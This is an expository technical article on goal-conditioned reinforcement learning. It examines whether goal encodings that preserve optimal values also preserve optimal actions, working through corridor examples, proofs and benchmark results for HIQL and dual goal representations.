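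Jong and Stone looked for irrelevant variables in a simulation on a 5 × 5 grid, where a taxi picks up a passenger at one of four landmarks and drives to another. They trained an agent 25 times and compared the learned action values statistically. While the passenger was waiting at a landmark, the destination did not affect the best action in any cell. Once the passenger was on board, the destination mattered in all but four cells, where going north was optimal for every destination. The test did not check whether the destinations had the same value. Some that called for different actions may also have had different values, so the result is an upper limit on how often two goals share a value but call for different actions.

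In Hyeon and colleagues' test environment, an agent on a 4 × 4 grid has to carry a red or a blue cube to a given cell. They calculated the residual exactly, over 120,960 combinations of state and goal, and got about 0.23 (a third of a bit, if the unit is nats). One reason it is so low is that the agent's gripper is empty in eight of every nine combinations. When the gripper is empty, the next action depends on which cube the agent needs but not on where the cube should go.

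Even when the residual is low on average, a conflict between goals at a single state can make the whole attempt fail. *InfoBot* (Goyal, Islam and colleagues, 2019) uses I(A;G|S) to find *decision states*, where the best action depends on the goal. Its example is a T-shaped maze with the agent at the bottom and a possible goal at each end of the top. On the way up, only the junction is a decision state. If the stem has nine cells and the arms are equally long, the residual is 0 in the stem and 1 bit at the junction, an average of 0.1 bits over the ten cells. But an agent that is given the value and not the goal picks the wrong arm half the time.

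If one arm were longer, the value would identify the goal, because the two goals would have different values at the junction. The value also identifies the goal once the agent has entered an arm. If the arms have three cells each, an agent one cell into the right arm is two steps from the right end and four from the left. The optimal action there still depends on the goal, but the value is enough to determine which goal it is.

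Goyal and colleagues also trained agents with a penalty on I(A;G|S), so that the goal would affect their actions only where this brought enough extra reward. After training on mazes with two rooms, an agent trained this way solved mazes with ten small rooms almost every time, while a standard agent solved fewer than half. In buildings made of rooms and doors, a good policy can apparently ignore the goal most of the time.

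### Can the agent find the direction by trying?

So far the agent has had no memory. One might object that a real agent could take a step, check whether the value went up, and turn back if it didn't.

This works in the corridor. An agent at cell 0 with value −3 goes right. If the value rises to −2, the target is on the right and the agent carries on. If it falls to −4, the target is on the left and the agent has to turn back, so the trip takes five steps instead of three. If both targets are equally likely, the detour adds one step on average, and it happens at most once because the direction to the target never changes.

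Swimming bacteria solve a similar problem. *The type IV pilus steering committee*, a review of how bacteria steer, reports that *E. coli* and *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* mainly compare a chemical's current concentration with its concentration a moment ago. *P. aeruginosa* cells respond to changes in concentration over time even when researchers tether them to a surface and let chemicals flow past.

Memory makes a large difference in the corridor. Hyeon and colleagues test agents that get a new encoding of the goal at every step but choose each action from the current state and encoding alone. In the corridor, such an agent would get the current distance and have to choose either direction with equal probability in every cell. It would reach the target with probability 1, but the expected number of steps is infinite if the corridor is unbounded. An agent that remembers the last value needs at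 most two extra steps.

After one step, though, the agent with memory has two entries of the value function, so it isn't choosing from a single value. It got the second entry by taking a step, but it could have looked it up instead. It also needs a new value after each step. If it receives only the value calculated at the start, it learns nothing by trying a step.

The number of extra steps rises with the number of actions. If only one of k actions helps and each mistake takes one step to undo, the agent may have to try k − 1 wrong actions first, and each adds two steps. That is up to 2(k − 1) extra steps, and k − 1 on average. For a goal in an adjacent cell of the grid, that is six at most and three on average. In a winding maze, the agent may have to take extra steps at every junction.

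Sometimes a wrong move doesn't change the value. In a building with 1,001 rooms where every room has a door to every other, the 1,000 possible targets all have value −1, and the residual is about 10 bits. If the agent enters a wrong room, the target is still one step away, so the agent learns only that this room isn't the target. It needs about 500 extra steps on average. Jones and Kinnersley (2026), in *The directional localization game on graphs*, study searches where each probe of a location returns the direction of a hidden target instead of its distance. In a network like this building, one such probe finds the target.

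Trial and error also requires that the agent can get back to the state where it made the choice. If the way back takes ten steps, a wrong try takes eleven in total, and if there is no way back, the agent has failed. The usual assumption in reinforcement learning is *ergodicity*, which means that the agent can eventually reach every state from every other. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (2012) points out that most physical systems don't satisfy this assumption, because they would break before the agent had explored much.

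An agent stands on a ledge with a drop on either side and a target at the bottom of one of them. It receives −1 per step until it reaches the target, with γ = 0.9. Jumping down the correct side is worth −1, and jumping down the wrong side is worth −10, because the agent then receives −1 forever. Before the jump, the value is −1 for both targets, even though they call for different jumps. An agent that knows only the value must therefore guess, and it gets −5.5 on average. After a wrong jump, the value falls to −10, and the agent knows which side it should have chosen.

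Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, call such a choice the "Heaven or Hell" problem, in which one action leads to high reward forever, the other leads to low reward forever, and the agent can't tell which is which. They note that nearly all of learning theory assumes that agents can recover from any error. They instead let the agent ask a mentor, who demonstrates the right action. They prove that under certain assumptions, including that similar situations call for similar actions, the agent can come to perform about as well as the mentor while asking less and less often. On the ledge, a single demonstration would supply the one bit of information that the value leaves out.

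## Does a goal encoding that preserves value also preserve the right action?

An actor that receives only the distance to its target can't choose a direction. Many agents learn their goal encodings while learning a value function, and that training doesn't rule out such an encoding. One published proof shows that an encoding which preserves the optimal value also preserves the optimal action. Another shows that it may not, but the two proofs are about different encodings, so both are correct.

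### Why agents compress their goals

Agents often split a long task between two parts. A *planner* takes the distant goal and proposes a subgoal, such as a state to reach 25 steps from now. A *controller* then picks the individual actions. HIQL, the method that learns values from recorded behaviour, works this way. Its controller never receives the final goal, so its only information about the goal is what the planner passes to it.

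HIQL's planner predicts ten numbers to represent a subgoal. To pass on the whole subgoal as a colour image of 64 × 64 pixels, it would have to predict 12,288 numbers, including those for the shadows and the texture of the floor. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, describes other planners that pass on a short phrase such as "move arm forward", or an image of the desired scene.

HIQL learns its ten-number code for the goal as part of the value function. One network turns the goal into the code, and another turns the state and the code into a value. Training adjusts both networks until the values fit the recordings. The controller then receives the code instead of the goal, although training only required the code to give the right values.

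### The proof that preserving value is enough

Park and colleagues justify this design with a theorem. Let φ(g) be a goal-only encoding, and suppose that some function V_φ recovers the optimal value from it:

V_φ(s, φ(g)) = V\*(s,g) for every state s and every goal g

Then there is a policy that receives only s and φ(g) and is optimal for every goal.

To prove it, take an agent in state s and write z for the code φ(g). All actions earn the same immediate reward, so the best action again leads to the neighbouring state s′ with the highest V\*(s′,g). By assumption, V\*(s′,g) equals V_φ(s′,z) at every neighbour. The neighbours therefore rank in the same order whether the agent knows g or only z, so the same actions are optimal.

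Park and colleagues assume that outcomes are certain, but the argument also works for random outcomes if V_φ(s′,z) is averaged over the possible next states. The argument does depend on their other two assumptions. The values must agree at the neighbouring states as well as at s, because the proof compares neighbours. The same z must also be valid at all of these states, which is guaranteed only if the encoding does not depend on the state.

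### Value-sufficient and action-sufficient encodings

Hyeon and colleagues let the encoding depend on the current state too, so that Z = φ(S,G), and define two properties that it may have. It is *action-sufficient* if the goal adds nothing about the optimal action once the state and the code are known:

Δ_A = I(A;G|S,Z) = 0

It is *value-sufficient* if the goal adds nothing about the optimal value:

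Δ_V = I(V;G|S,Z) = 0

The state and the goal together determine the value, so Δ_V is zero exactly when the state and the code also determine it. Otherwise, in some state, two goals with different values would share a code, and learning the goal would change the estimate of the value.

The idea of testing encodings against the optimal policy is older. In *Which Mutual-Information Representation Learning Objectives are Sufficient for Control?* (2021), Rakelly, Gupta and colleagues asked when an encoding of the *state* keeps enough information to learn and represent the optimal policy. They found that, under mild assumptions, two popular training objectives can produce encodings that lack this information.

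In the corridor, a goal encoding can preserve the value without preserving the best action, and vice versa. If the agent is at cell 0 and the target is equally likely to be at 1, −1, 3 or −3, the value is −1 or −3 and the best action is left or right, so each carries one bit of information about the target.

| Code that the controller receives | Δ_V (bits) | Δ_A (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Displacement, s − g | 0 | 0 |
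| Distance, \|s − g\| | 0 | 1 |
| Direction, left or right | 1 | 0 |
| The same code for every target | 1 | 1 |

Hyeon and colleagues found the same pattern on their 4 × 4 grid with two cubes. One encoding kept only the direction from the agent to the cube, the direction from the cube to its destination, which cube the agent needs, and what the gripper holds. Its information loss was 0.99 for the value but 0.0003 for the action. A second encoding replaced the two directions with the corresponding distances. It lost no information about the value, and its loss for the action was about 0.08.

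### What the controller loses

Hyeon and colleagues measure a controller's error by how far its action probabilities π(A|S,Z) are from the optimal ones, using the average Kullback–Leibler divergence. This error splits exactly into two parts:

error = E[ D( P(A|S,Z) ‖ π(A|S,Z) ) ] + I(A;G|S,Z)

The *modelling error*, on the left, is the distance between the controller's policy and the best policy based on the state and the code. The *representation error*, on the right, is Δ_A.

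The proof puts P(A|S,Z) between the two policies:

log [P(A|S,G) / π(A|S,Z)] = log [P(A|S,G) / P(A|S,Z)] + log [P(A|S,Z) / π(A|S,Z)]

The average log ratio between P(A|S,G) and P(A|S,Z) is, by definition, the conditional mutual information. The average of the remaining log ratio is the divergence between P(A|S,Z) and the controller's policy, because P(A|S,Z) is the average of P(A|S,G) over all goals that share the code.

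For example, suppose the target is at 1 or −1 with equal probability and the controller receives only the distance. A controller that chooses its direction by tossing a coin does as well as this code allows, so it has no modelling error, but its representation error is 1 bit. A controller that goes right three times in four has a total error of about 1.21 bits. The extra 0.21 bits are modelling error, which more training could remove. More data or computing power can't remove the other 1 bit, because the distance doesn't show which side the target is on.

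The representation error itself breaks down further when the encoding is value-sufficient:

Δ_A = I(A;G|S,V) − I(A;Z|S,V)

The term I(A;G|S,V) is the residual from the last section, the information the goal still provides about the action once the state and value are known. The code reduces this residual by the amount of information it provides about the action among goals of equal value.

The formula follows from splitting the residual into what the code provides and what the goal adds after that:

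I(A;G|S,V) = I(A;Z|S,V) + I(A;G|S,V,Z)

If the encoding is value-sufficient, the state and the code determine V, so V is redundant in the last term, which equals Δ_A. For encodings that lose some information about V, Hyeon and colleagues derive the same formula with I(A;V|S,Z) added to the right-hand side.

In the corridor, the residual is 1 bit. The displacement removes all of it, but the distance removes none. On the grid with cubes, the code with two distances reduces the residual from about 0.23 bits to 0.08, or by roughly two thirds. A value-sufficient code can therefore be anywhere from useless to perfect for choosing among goals of equal value, and training on values does not favour either extreme.

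### Matching one value or a whole column

The theorem of Park and colleagues doesn't apply here, though it still seems to rule this out. To see why, compare the distance with a similar-looking goal-only encoding, the absolute value |g|. Both merge targets 3 and −3 when the agent is at cell 0.

| Agent's cell s | V\*(s,3) | V\*(s,−3) | \|g\| for the two targets | \|s − g\| for the two targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
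| −1 | −4 | −2 | 3 and 3 | 4 and 2 |
| 0 | −3 | −3 | 3 and 3 | 3 and 3 |
| 1 | −2 | −4 | 3 and 3 | 2 and 4 |

The goal-only code |g| doesn't depend on the agent's position, so it also merges the two targets when the agent is at cell −1 or 1, where their values differ. No function of the state and |g| gives the right value for both targets there, so the encoding fails the theorem's condition. The state-dependent code |s − g| merges the targets only when the agent is at cell 0, where their values are equal. It therefore meets the condition for value-sufficiency in every cell, but at cell 0 it doesn't show which way the agent should move.

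The proof fails at the step where the agent evaluates its neighbouring cells. At cell 0, the code for target 3 is 3, and the function that recovers the value is V_φ(s,z) = −z. Applying this function to cells 1 and −1 with the same code gives −3 for both. The correct values are −2 and −4, but the agent would need the codes 2 and 4 to get them, and it could compute those only if it knew the target.

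A goal-only encoding may merge two goals only if their values agree from every state. It therefore preserves the whole value function, which is enough to find the best action when all actions earn the same reward. A state-dependent encoding may merge two goals if their values agree at the current state, so it only has to preserve the value at that state.

Hyeon and colleagues point out that goal-only encodings are a special case of state-dependent ones, and conclude that their results apply to both. The two formulas do, since they hold for any encoding, but the counterexample doesn't, because its encoding, |s − g|, depends on the state as well as the goal.

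A goal-only encoding can still fail if the training covers too few states, because the condition Δ_V = 0 applies only to the state-goal pairs that occur. If the agent were at cell 0 in every recording, |g| would count as value-sufficient because it gives the right value there, but it would still merge the goals 3 and −3. Hyeon and colleagues therefore use a separate term, *strict* value-sufficiency, for encodings that give the right value at every state.

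### The encoding that HIQL used

Park and colleagues proved their theorem for φ(g) but ran their experiments with an encoding of the goal and the state together, because it generally performed better. They acknowledge in an appendix that this "might lose the sufficiency property". They suggest that goals may be easier for the agent to use when described relative to its own position; for example, a robot in a maze needs to know only how far it has to go in each direction.

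They argue that little is lost in practice. Scaling the ten numbers to a fixed length leaves nine free, and they expect this tight limit to make the network use its capacity for the goal and refer to the state only where necessary. But the limit could have the opposite effect. On a square grid, the displacement takes two numbers and the distance takes one, and both give exact values, so a shortage of space could favor encoding the distance.

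In tasks with camera images, Park and colleagues also let the controller's training signal adjust the encoding, and report that this helped the encoding keep information needed for control. This adjustment would be unnecessary if learning the values already guaranteed that the encoding kept that information.

### Goal-only encodings have to keep everything

Goal-only encodings avoid the problem, but Hyeon and colleagues prove that a strictly value-sufficient one can't discard any information about the goal if the value is zero at the goal and nowhere else. This is a natural assumption, and it holds when the reward is −1 per step.

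Suppose two different goals, g₁ and g₂, had the same code. Their values would then be equal from every state, including g₁ itself:

V\*(g₁,g₂) = V\*(g₁,g₁) = 0

But the value is zero only at the goal, so g₁ must equal g₂. Different goals therefore get different codes (the encoding is *injective*), and anyone who has the code could in principle work out the goal.

This is a problem when goals are camera images. Two photographs of the same scene in slightly different light are different goals, so the encoding has to represent them differently. The planner must then predict the light as well as the scene, which is the kind of detail that compression was meant to remove.

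Strict value-sufficiency also limits how small the code can be. Neural networks normally compute continuous functions, and no continuous function can map a region of ten or more dimensions into nine without sending some different points to the same point. A goal-only version of HIQL's code could therefore be strictly value-sufficient only if the goals varied in at most nine independent ways.

### Dual goal representations

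Park, Mann and Levine (2025), in *Dual Goal Representations*, nevertheless claim both that a goal-only encoding can preserve the best action and that it can remove noise. They encode a goal by its temporal distance from every state. Target 3 in the corridor becomes the whole list of distances …, 4, 3, 2, 1, 0, 1, …, which is the V\* column without its minus signs. In general the code is a function rather than a short list of numbers:

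φ(g) = the function that assigns d\*(s,g) to each state s

Here the agent receives a single reward of 1 for being at the goal, discounted by γ per step. If outcomes are certain and the goal is d steps away, then V\* = γᵈ. The paper inverts this formula to define d\* as the logarithm of V\* to base γ, a definition that also applies when outcomes are random.

Their first theorem is that this code is enough to act optimally. A policy can take the function, look up each possible next state s′, and choose the action with the highest average of γ^d\*(s′,g), which equals V\*(s′,g). The agent gets the reward for being at the goal, not for the move that takes it there, so all moves from a given state earn the same immediate reward, and the action with the highest average also has the highest Q\*. Averaging the distances instead could change how gambles rank, as squaring the values did.

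The second theorem concerns noise. Park, Mann and Levine assume that the world has underlying states, such as the positions of a robot and the objects around it, and that each one can produce many different observations. No two underlying states produce the same observation. The agent gets its reward when its observation and the goal come from the same underlying state. Two photographs of the same scene in different light, used as goals, therefore give the same reward in every situation. They have the same V\* and the same temporal distance from every state, so their codes are identical.

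This doesn't contradict the injectivity result, because its assumption no longer holds. The agent has now arrived whenever it is in the right underlying state, even if its camera image differs from the goal image. Many observations therefore have the same value as the goal, and the argument that g₁ must be g₂ shows only that both come from the same underlying state. The code must still keep everything about the underlying state but can drop any other information in the image.

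What counts as noise therefore depends on the reward. A value-preserving goal-only encoding must keep every difference that affects whether the agent counts as having reached the goal. If the goal includes the exact position of every joint in a robot arm, the encoding has to keep all of those positions, even when only the cube on the table matters. *Dual Goal Representations* rewards the agent during training when the observation equals the goal, since an agent that sees only images doesn't know the underlying state. The second theorem doesn't cover this reward when observations are noisy, so any robustness to noise must come from the network treating similar images alike.

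### Shortening the list of distances

An agent can't store a distance from every state in a large environment, but it can store the goal's distances from a few fixed *landmarks*. In the corridor, a single landmark at cell 0 gives the code |g|, which is the same for targets 3 and −3. A second landmark at cell 1 separates them, because target 3 is at distances 3 and 2 from the landmarks, while target −3 is at distances 3 and 4. These two landmarks distinguish every target in the corridor. *Do Better Goal Representations Improve Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning?* (Sakib, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) used 64 or 256 landmarks with exact distances in simulated mazes, but this didn't consistently improve on learned codes.

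Park, Mann and Levine use another approximation. They train a vector ψ(s) for each state and a vector φ(g) for each goal so that their dot product gives the value, V(s,g) = ψ(s) · φ(g). They then use φ(g) to encode the goal.

Zemtsov, Bobrin and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Advantage Fields*, point out that this code contains a direction. When the agent moves from s to s′, its value changes by

V(s′,g) − V(s,g) = φ(g) · (ψ(s′) − ψ(s))

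The goal code φ(g) is therefore the gradient of the value function with respect to the state vector ψ. An agent that knows how each action changes ψ can rank the actions by the dot product of each change with φ(g).

Squared distance illustrates this because its negative is exactly the dot product of a state vector and a goal vector. Squaring keeps the neighbours in the same order, and only that order matters when outcomes are certain. Let ψ(s) = (s², s, 1) and φ(g) = (−1, 2g, −g²), so that their product is −(s − g)². For target 3, the code φ(g) is (−1, 6, −9). Moving right from cell 0 changes ψ by (1, 1, 0), which changes the product by −1 + 6 = 5. Moving left changes ψ by (1, −1, 0), which changes the product by −1 − 6 = −7, so the agent goes right. For target −3, the middle number of the code is −6 and the two results swap, so the agent goes left.

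The two targets have the same value at cell 0 but different codes. The method of Zemtsov and colleagues requires a code that depends only on the goal. If the code also depended on the state, it would change during the move, and the change in value would no longer be a simple product.

### Learning the encoding from action values

Designers who want the encoding to depend on the state can train it to predict action values instead of state values. Hyeon and colleagues call an encoding *Q-sufficient* if some function q recovers the optimal action values from it:

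Q\*(s,a,g) = q(s,a,φ(s,g))

A Q-sufficient encoding is also action-sufficient if the optimal policy divides its probability equally among tied actions. If two goals have the same code in state s, they have the same action values there, and so the same optimal actions with the same probabilities. The result also holds for any other tie-breaking rule that depends only on the state, the action and the code.

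This works for state-dependent encodings because the action values at s already include the comparison between neighbours. At cell 0, moving right has value −1 and moving left has value −3 if the target is at 1. These values are swapped if the target is at −1, so a Q-sufficient code can't merge the two targets.

The equation has to hold for bad actions as well as good ones. Hyeon and colleagues state it as holding "almost surely" for A, their symbol for the optimal action, but their proof needs it for every action. This matters because the value of the best action is just V\*. If the equation had to hold only for the best actions, the distance would satisfy it without indicating the direction. An agent that learns action values from recordings therefore needs examples of actions that were wrong for a given goal. Flawless demonstrations can provide them if the designer pairs the recorded actions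 with goals that the demonstrator wasn't pursuing.

A Q-sufficient code contains more information than the controller needs. It is also value-sufficient, because the state value is the highest action value, so it must distinguish targets 1 and 3 even though both require a move to the right. If the code depends only on the goal and works at every state, the injectivity result applies and the code can't discard any information about the goal.

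### Learning the encoding from the controller's predictions

As a remedy, Hyeon and colleagues recommend training the encoding together with the controller, which predicts the action from a state and the code for a goal. The loss is the average of −log π(A|S,φ(S,G)), which is small when the controller gives high probability to the correct actions. Training on this loss adjusts both the encoding and the controller, so the code comes to contain whatever helps to predict actions.

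They prove that a low loss guarantees a nearly action-sufficient encoding:

Δ_A ≤ loss − H(A|S,G)

H(A|S,G) is the uncertainty about the action that remains when the state and goal are known, and it comes from ties between optimal actions. Subtracting it from the loss leaves the average of log [P(A|S,G) / π(A|S,Z)], which is the controller's error. This error is the sum of the modelling error and Δ_A. The modelling error can't be negative, so Δ_A can't exceed the controller's error, which proves the bound.

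In the corridor, only one move is optimal until the agent arrives, so H(A|S,G) = 0 and the bound equals the loss. If a controller always gives the correct move a probability of 95 per cent, its loss is 0.07 bits, and its code lacks at most 0.07 bits of information about the move. If the code contained only the distance, and targets were equally likely on either side, the loss couldn't fall below 1 bit. On more complicated tasks nobody knows H(A|S,G), so the bound can't be calculated, but any reduction in the loss still lowers the bound by the same amount.

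The theorem assumes that the recorded actions are optimal. When they aren't, the method gives more weight to those that led to a higher value. The value function is still useful here because the method uses it to compare two successive states instead of describing the goal by one number. But if the weights fail to pick out the best actions, a low loss only guarantees that the code preserves what is needed to predict the remaining mixture of good and bad actions.

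The bound also concerns codes that the encoder computes from real goals. When the agent runs, the controller receives codes that the planner predicts, which may not all match real goals. An uncompressed goal is perfectly action-sufficient, so action-sufficiency alone doesn't make an encoding useful, because the planner must also be able to predict it.

An action-sufficient code may be valid for only one step. If the agent is at cell 0 and the target is at cell 3, the code "right" is enough for the controller, but the agent would walk past the target if the planner didn't update the code. HIQL avoids this by running its planner at every step. Some robots run their planners less often to save time, and *Physical AI* recommends tracking a subgoal's age so that the robot can detect when it is out of date. A goal-only code remains correct until the goal changes.

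## What happens when agents act on value-based goal encodings?

An encoding can preserve the value and still lose the direction to the goal, but the proofs don't show how much this hurts an agent's performance in practice. Experiments on a small grid, with simulated robot arms and in mazes seem to give conflicting results. On the grid, agents fail when their encoding merges goals that need different actions. With the robot arms, encodings learned from state values do much worse than encodings learned from actions, although merged goals may explain only part of the difference. In the mazes, random goal codes do about as well as exact ones, because they still give goals in different places different codes.

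### A grid small enough to calculate

Hyeon and colleagues designed their two-cube grid so that they could calculate every quantity exactly. The agent can move in four directions, pick up a cube or put one down. The positions of the agent and the cubes and the contents of the gripper give 4,352 possible states. Each goal is to leave a particular cube in one of the 16 cells, so there are 32 goals. A search backwards from the finished arrangements gives the exact number of steps from every state to every goal, and V\* is minus that number.

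Four reference encodings mark out the extremes:

| Encoding | What it keeps | Value gap Δ_V | Action gap Δ_A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | The displacements from agent to cube and from cube to destination | 0 | 0 |
| Signs | Only the signs of these displacements | 0.99 | 0.0003 |
| Distances | Only the two distances | 0 | 0.08 |
| Value alone | V\* | 0 | 0.23 |

The signs are almost enough for choosing actions, because an agent that has to go up and to the left doesn't need to know how far. The remaining 0.0003 comes from states in which the agent is holding the wrong cube. It has to put that cube down before it can fetch the right one, and it can often carry the wrong cube part of the way without taking extra steps. But it mustn't drop the cube on the destination, and the signs don't determine exactly which cell that is.

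The code with two distances leaves out which cube the agent needs. The agent knows where both cubes are, so it can usually work this out from the distance, but not when both are equally far away. It also doesn't know which way to go once it has picked up the right cube. With the value alone, it knows only the length of the whole trip, which fits even more combinations of cube and destination.

Hyeon and colleagues generated 2,000 more encodings at random to cover the range between these extremes. Some kept only whether a displacement was odd or even, some capped the displacement at one, two or three cells, and some left out which cube was the target.

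For each encoding, they calculated a policy rather than training a controller. The policy averages the optimal action probabilities over all goals that share a code. It has no modelling error, so any shortfall comes from the encoding. They ran it 50 times on each of 600 tasks and generally allowed six steps more than the shortest solution. Each wrong move adds two steps, so the agent could make three and still finish in time.

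Success depended much more on the action gap than on the value gap. The agent did well with the full code and with the signs, even though the signs lose most of the information about distance. It did badly with the value alone, and its success with the two distances fell in between. An average action gap of 0.23 per step can add up over a task, which can take 14 steps even without mistakes.

Among encodings with a value gap below 0.2, success rose with I(A;Z|S,V), the information that the code provides about the action among goals of equal value. This is hardly a separate finding, because the action gap of a value-sufficient code is 0.23 minus this quantity.

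Hyeon and colleagues acknowledge that the strength of the correlation also depends on which encodings the random generator produced. The grid shows that an agent can fail with a code that gives perfect values, but it doesn't show that training on values would produce such a code, because none of these encodings came from training.

### Robot arms with perfect subgoals

Hyeon and colleagues tested trained encodings on OGBench, a benchmark of simulated tasks for goal-reaching agents that learn offline. In its cube tasks, a robot arm has to move two, three or four cubes into a given arrangement. The agents learn from 100 million recorded steps in which an arm picks up cubes and puts them down in random places.

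The agents were versions of HIQL, in which a planner proposes a subgoal and a controller moves the arm. When such an agent fails, the planner may have chosen a bad subgoal, or the controller may have failed to reach a good one. To test the controller alone, Hyeon and colleagues replaced the planner with one supplied by the benchmark. At each step, the controller received the code for a state further along an optimal trajectory.

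One experiment compared two controllers. The first used an encoding trained to predict state values, as in HIQL. The second used an encoding trained jointly with the controller to predict actions. Both received perfect subgoals, but the controller with the value-based encoding succeeded far less often.

Bad values could have caused the problem, so Hyeon and colleagues took pairs of states along optimal trajectories and checked how often the later state had the higher value. It usually did, so the value function had learned which states were closer to the goal.

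The distance in the corridor would also score perfectly on this check, because it always shrinks as the agent approaches its target. Values can therefore be good even when the code lacks the direction. The check doesn't cover states off the optimal trajectory or small differences between neighbouring states, where learned values may be less reliable. But both controllers learned from recorded actions weighted by estimated values, so errors in those values should have hurt both.

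### Which encoding works best on whole tasks?

The table shows how often complete agents, with their own planners, reached the goal. The last two columns are for agents that have no planner and receive the whole goal uncompressed. Of these two, GCIQL learns action values and GCIVL learns only state values.

| Task | HIQL, value-based encoding | HIQL, action-based encoding | GCIQL | GCIVL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
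| Two cubes | 0.26 | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.36 |
| Three cubes | 0.16 | 0.41 | 0.30 | 0.08 |
| Four cubes | 0.01 | 0.28 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Cubes, from camera images | 0.05 | 0.53 | 0.01 | 0.13 |
| Two cubes, noisy recordings | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.13 | 0.20 |
| Three cubes, noisy recordings | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Four cubes, noisy recordings | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

With an action-based encoding, HIQL did better on every task, and the improvement was largest for images. The improvement was smaller when the recordings contained many random movements. This fits the theory, which guarantees a good encoding only if the recorded actions are close to optimal.

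The difference remained with a more flexible policy, which can represent several good actions at once. With three cubes, this policy scored 0.15 using the value-based encoding and 0.45 using the action-based one.

But the action-based encoding also has the advantage of learning together with the controller that uses it, while the value-based one stays fixed once the values have been learned. An encoding learned from *action* values is a fairer comparison because it also stays fixed while the controller learns. With this encoding, HIQL scored 0.42 on two cubes, the same as with the action-based one. On three cubes it scored 0.32, about two thirds of the way from 0.16 to 0.41.

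This is the best evidence that the value-based codes lacked information about actions. The training differed mainly in whether the network predicted one value for each state or a value for each action, and a code that gives exact action values can't merge goals that need different actions. The evidence is still indirect. It comes from four training runs on each of two tasks, and Hyeon and colleagues measured the action gap on the grid but not for the robot arm.

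#### Codes that keep everything

If missing information were the only problem, the agent could use the raw subgoal. Hyeon and colleagues tried this and also tried an *autoencoder*, a network that compresses the goal so that another network can reconstruct it.

| What the planner passes on | Two cubes | Three cubes |
|---|---|---|
| Raw subgoal | 0.27 | 0.23 |
| Autoencoder code | 0.35 | 0.24 |
| Value-based code | 0.26 | 0.16 |
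| Action-value-based code | 0.42 | 0.32 |
| Action-based code | 0.42 | 0.41 |

The raw subgoal can't merge any goals, yet on two cubes it did no better than the value-based code. Hyeon and colleagues attribute this to the planner, which has to predict every detail of the subgoal, including irrelevant ones. An agent can therefore score low because its code lacks information or because its planner can't predict the code.

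The value-based code may have both problems. When Hyeon and colleagues compared the planner's predictions with the correct codes, the average squared error on two cubes was 0.53 for value-based codes and 0.30 for action-based ones. On three cubes, it was 0.66 and 0.45, respectively. Errors in two different codes aren't strictly comparable, but some of the improvement on whole tasks may well come from better planning. The test with perfect subgoals leaves out the planner, so differences in planning can't affect its results.

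#### The agent without a planner

On two cubes, GCIQL scored 0.69, well above every version of HIQL. GCIQL learns action values and has a single policy that receives the full goal, so it can't lose information through compression. On this task, splitting the agent into a planner and a controller apparently lowered the score by more than a better encoding could raise it.

The ranking changes on harder tasks, where HIQL with an action-based encoding beat GCIQL by 0.41 to 0.30 with three cubes and 0.28 to 0.01 with four. GCIQL's score on two cubes also fell from 0.69 to 0.13 when the recordings were noisy. An agent that needs a planner for long tasks also needs a good way to encode its subgoals, but a designer who can do without the planner can avoid the encoding problem.

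#### When learning from values helps

Learning a goal code from state values can also help. Park and colleagues tested their dual goal representations, which describe a goal by its distance from every state, on OGBench agents without a planner. These codes have 64 or 256 numbers and depend only on the goal. On a task with two cubes, replacing the raw goal with such a code raised GCIVL's success rate from 35 to 60 per cent. With contrastive reinforcement learning, which learns which states an agent is likely to reach, the success rate rose from 11 to 24 per cent. Over 13 tasks, GCIVL's average rose from 34 to 41 per cent.

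This result agrees with the theorem that a goal-only encoding preserves the best action if it gives the right value in every state. The goal-only encoding differs from HIQL's encoding in both size and what it depends on, so the comparison doesn't show which difference matters more.

The raw goal already contains all the information in the code, so the improvement must come from how the code presents it. But on two puzzles with camera images, GCIVL solved 22 and 65 per cent of the tasks with raw goals and none with dual codes. Park and colleagues suspect that this is because dual codes require the network to process the goal image separately from the current image. When they made the network process raw goal images separately, it also solved none.

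### Does a better goal encoding help in mazes?

Sakib and colleagues tested how much an agent would gain from a perfect goal encoding by comparing one with the dual encodings that agents learn. The perfect encoding lists the exact distances between the goal and a set of landmarks. The comparison used OGBench mazes in which the agent controls a moving point, a four-legged robot or a humanoid.

Exact and learned codes showed no statistically clear difference in six of nine comparisons. The exact code was better in two, and the learned code was better in the other. In the large maze with the four-legged robot, GCIVL reached the goal 30.0 per cent of the time with exact codes and 32.2 per cent with learned ones.

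They then damaged the exact codes by adding noise, either to all distances or only to the longest quarter. At its most extreme, noise in the longest quarter roughly reversed the order of distant goals but barely affected nearby ones. In the large maze, this lowered success by 6.4 points with GCIVL and 5.1 points with contrastive learning. Across all 16 settings they tried in that maze, no change exceeded 7.6 points or was statistically distinguishable from zero.

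Finally, they replaced all the distances with random numbers. GCIVL scored 31.9 per cent, about the same as with exact distances.

The one exception was a large maze with a moving point, where contrastive learning scored 43.0 per cent with exact codes and between 14.7 and 31.5 per cent with damaged ones. But the results with exact codes varied widely between training runs, and each damaged version had only two runs, so Sakib and colleagues don't draw conclusions from this difference.

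#### Why random codes can work

These results seem hard to reconcile with the failures on the grid. If random numbers can replace a goal code, it isn't obvious how a code with perfect values could make an agent fail at control.

This happens because Sakib and colleagues drew the noise once for each cell of the maze and kept it fixed throughout training. Suppose that target 3 in the corridor always has the code 0.41 and target −3 always has the code 0.87. Neither number is a distance, but a controller can learn to go right for 0.41 and left for 0.87, so the action gap is zero. The true distance from cell 0 is 3 for both targets, so it doesn't distinguish them.

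Details of the study support this reading. In the large maze, a code has 256 entries, so two cells are almost certain to have different random codes. When noise affects only the longest distances, most entries stay exact, and these alone should distinguish most goals. Sakib and colleagues also point out that, for an agent that has learned the maze, any code that identifies the goal's position already contains its distance from everywhere. They conclude that the agents used the code for little more than identifying the goal.

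Goals in the same cell share a code, but they are close together. Agents with these codes did about as well as agents with learned codes, which can differ between goals in the same cell.

The maze study therefore varied how codes arrange information about the goal but not whether they identify it, so it neither contradicts the grid experiment nor tests the same claim. A test of merged goals in these mazes could give the agent only its current distance from the goal, updated at every step. At a junction, two possible goals at the same distance in different directions would then produce the same code. Sakib and colleagues didn't include such a code.

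#### The agent's own position

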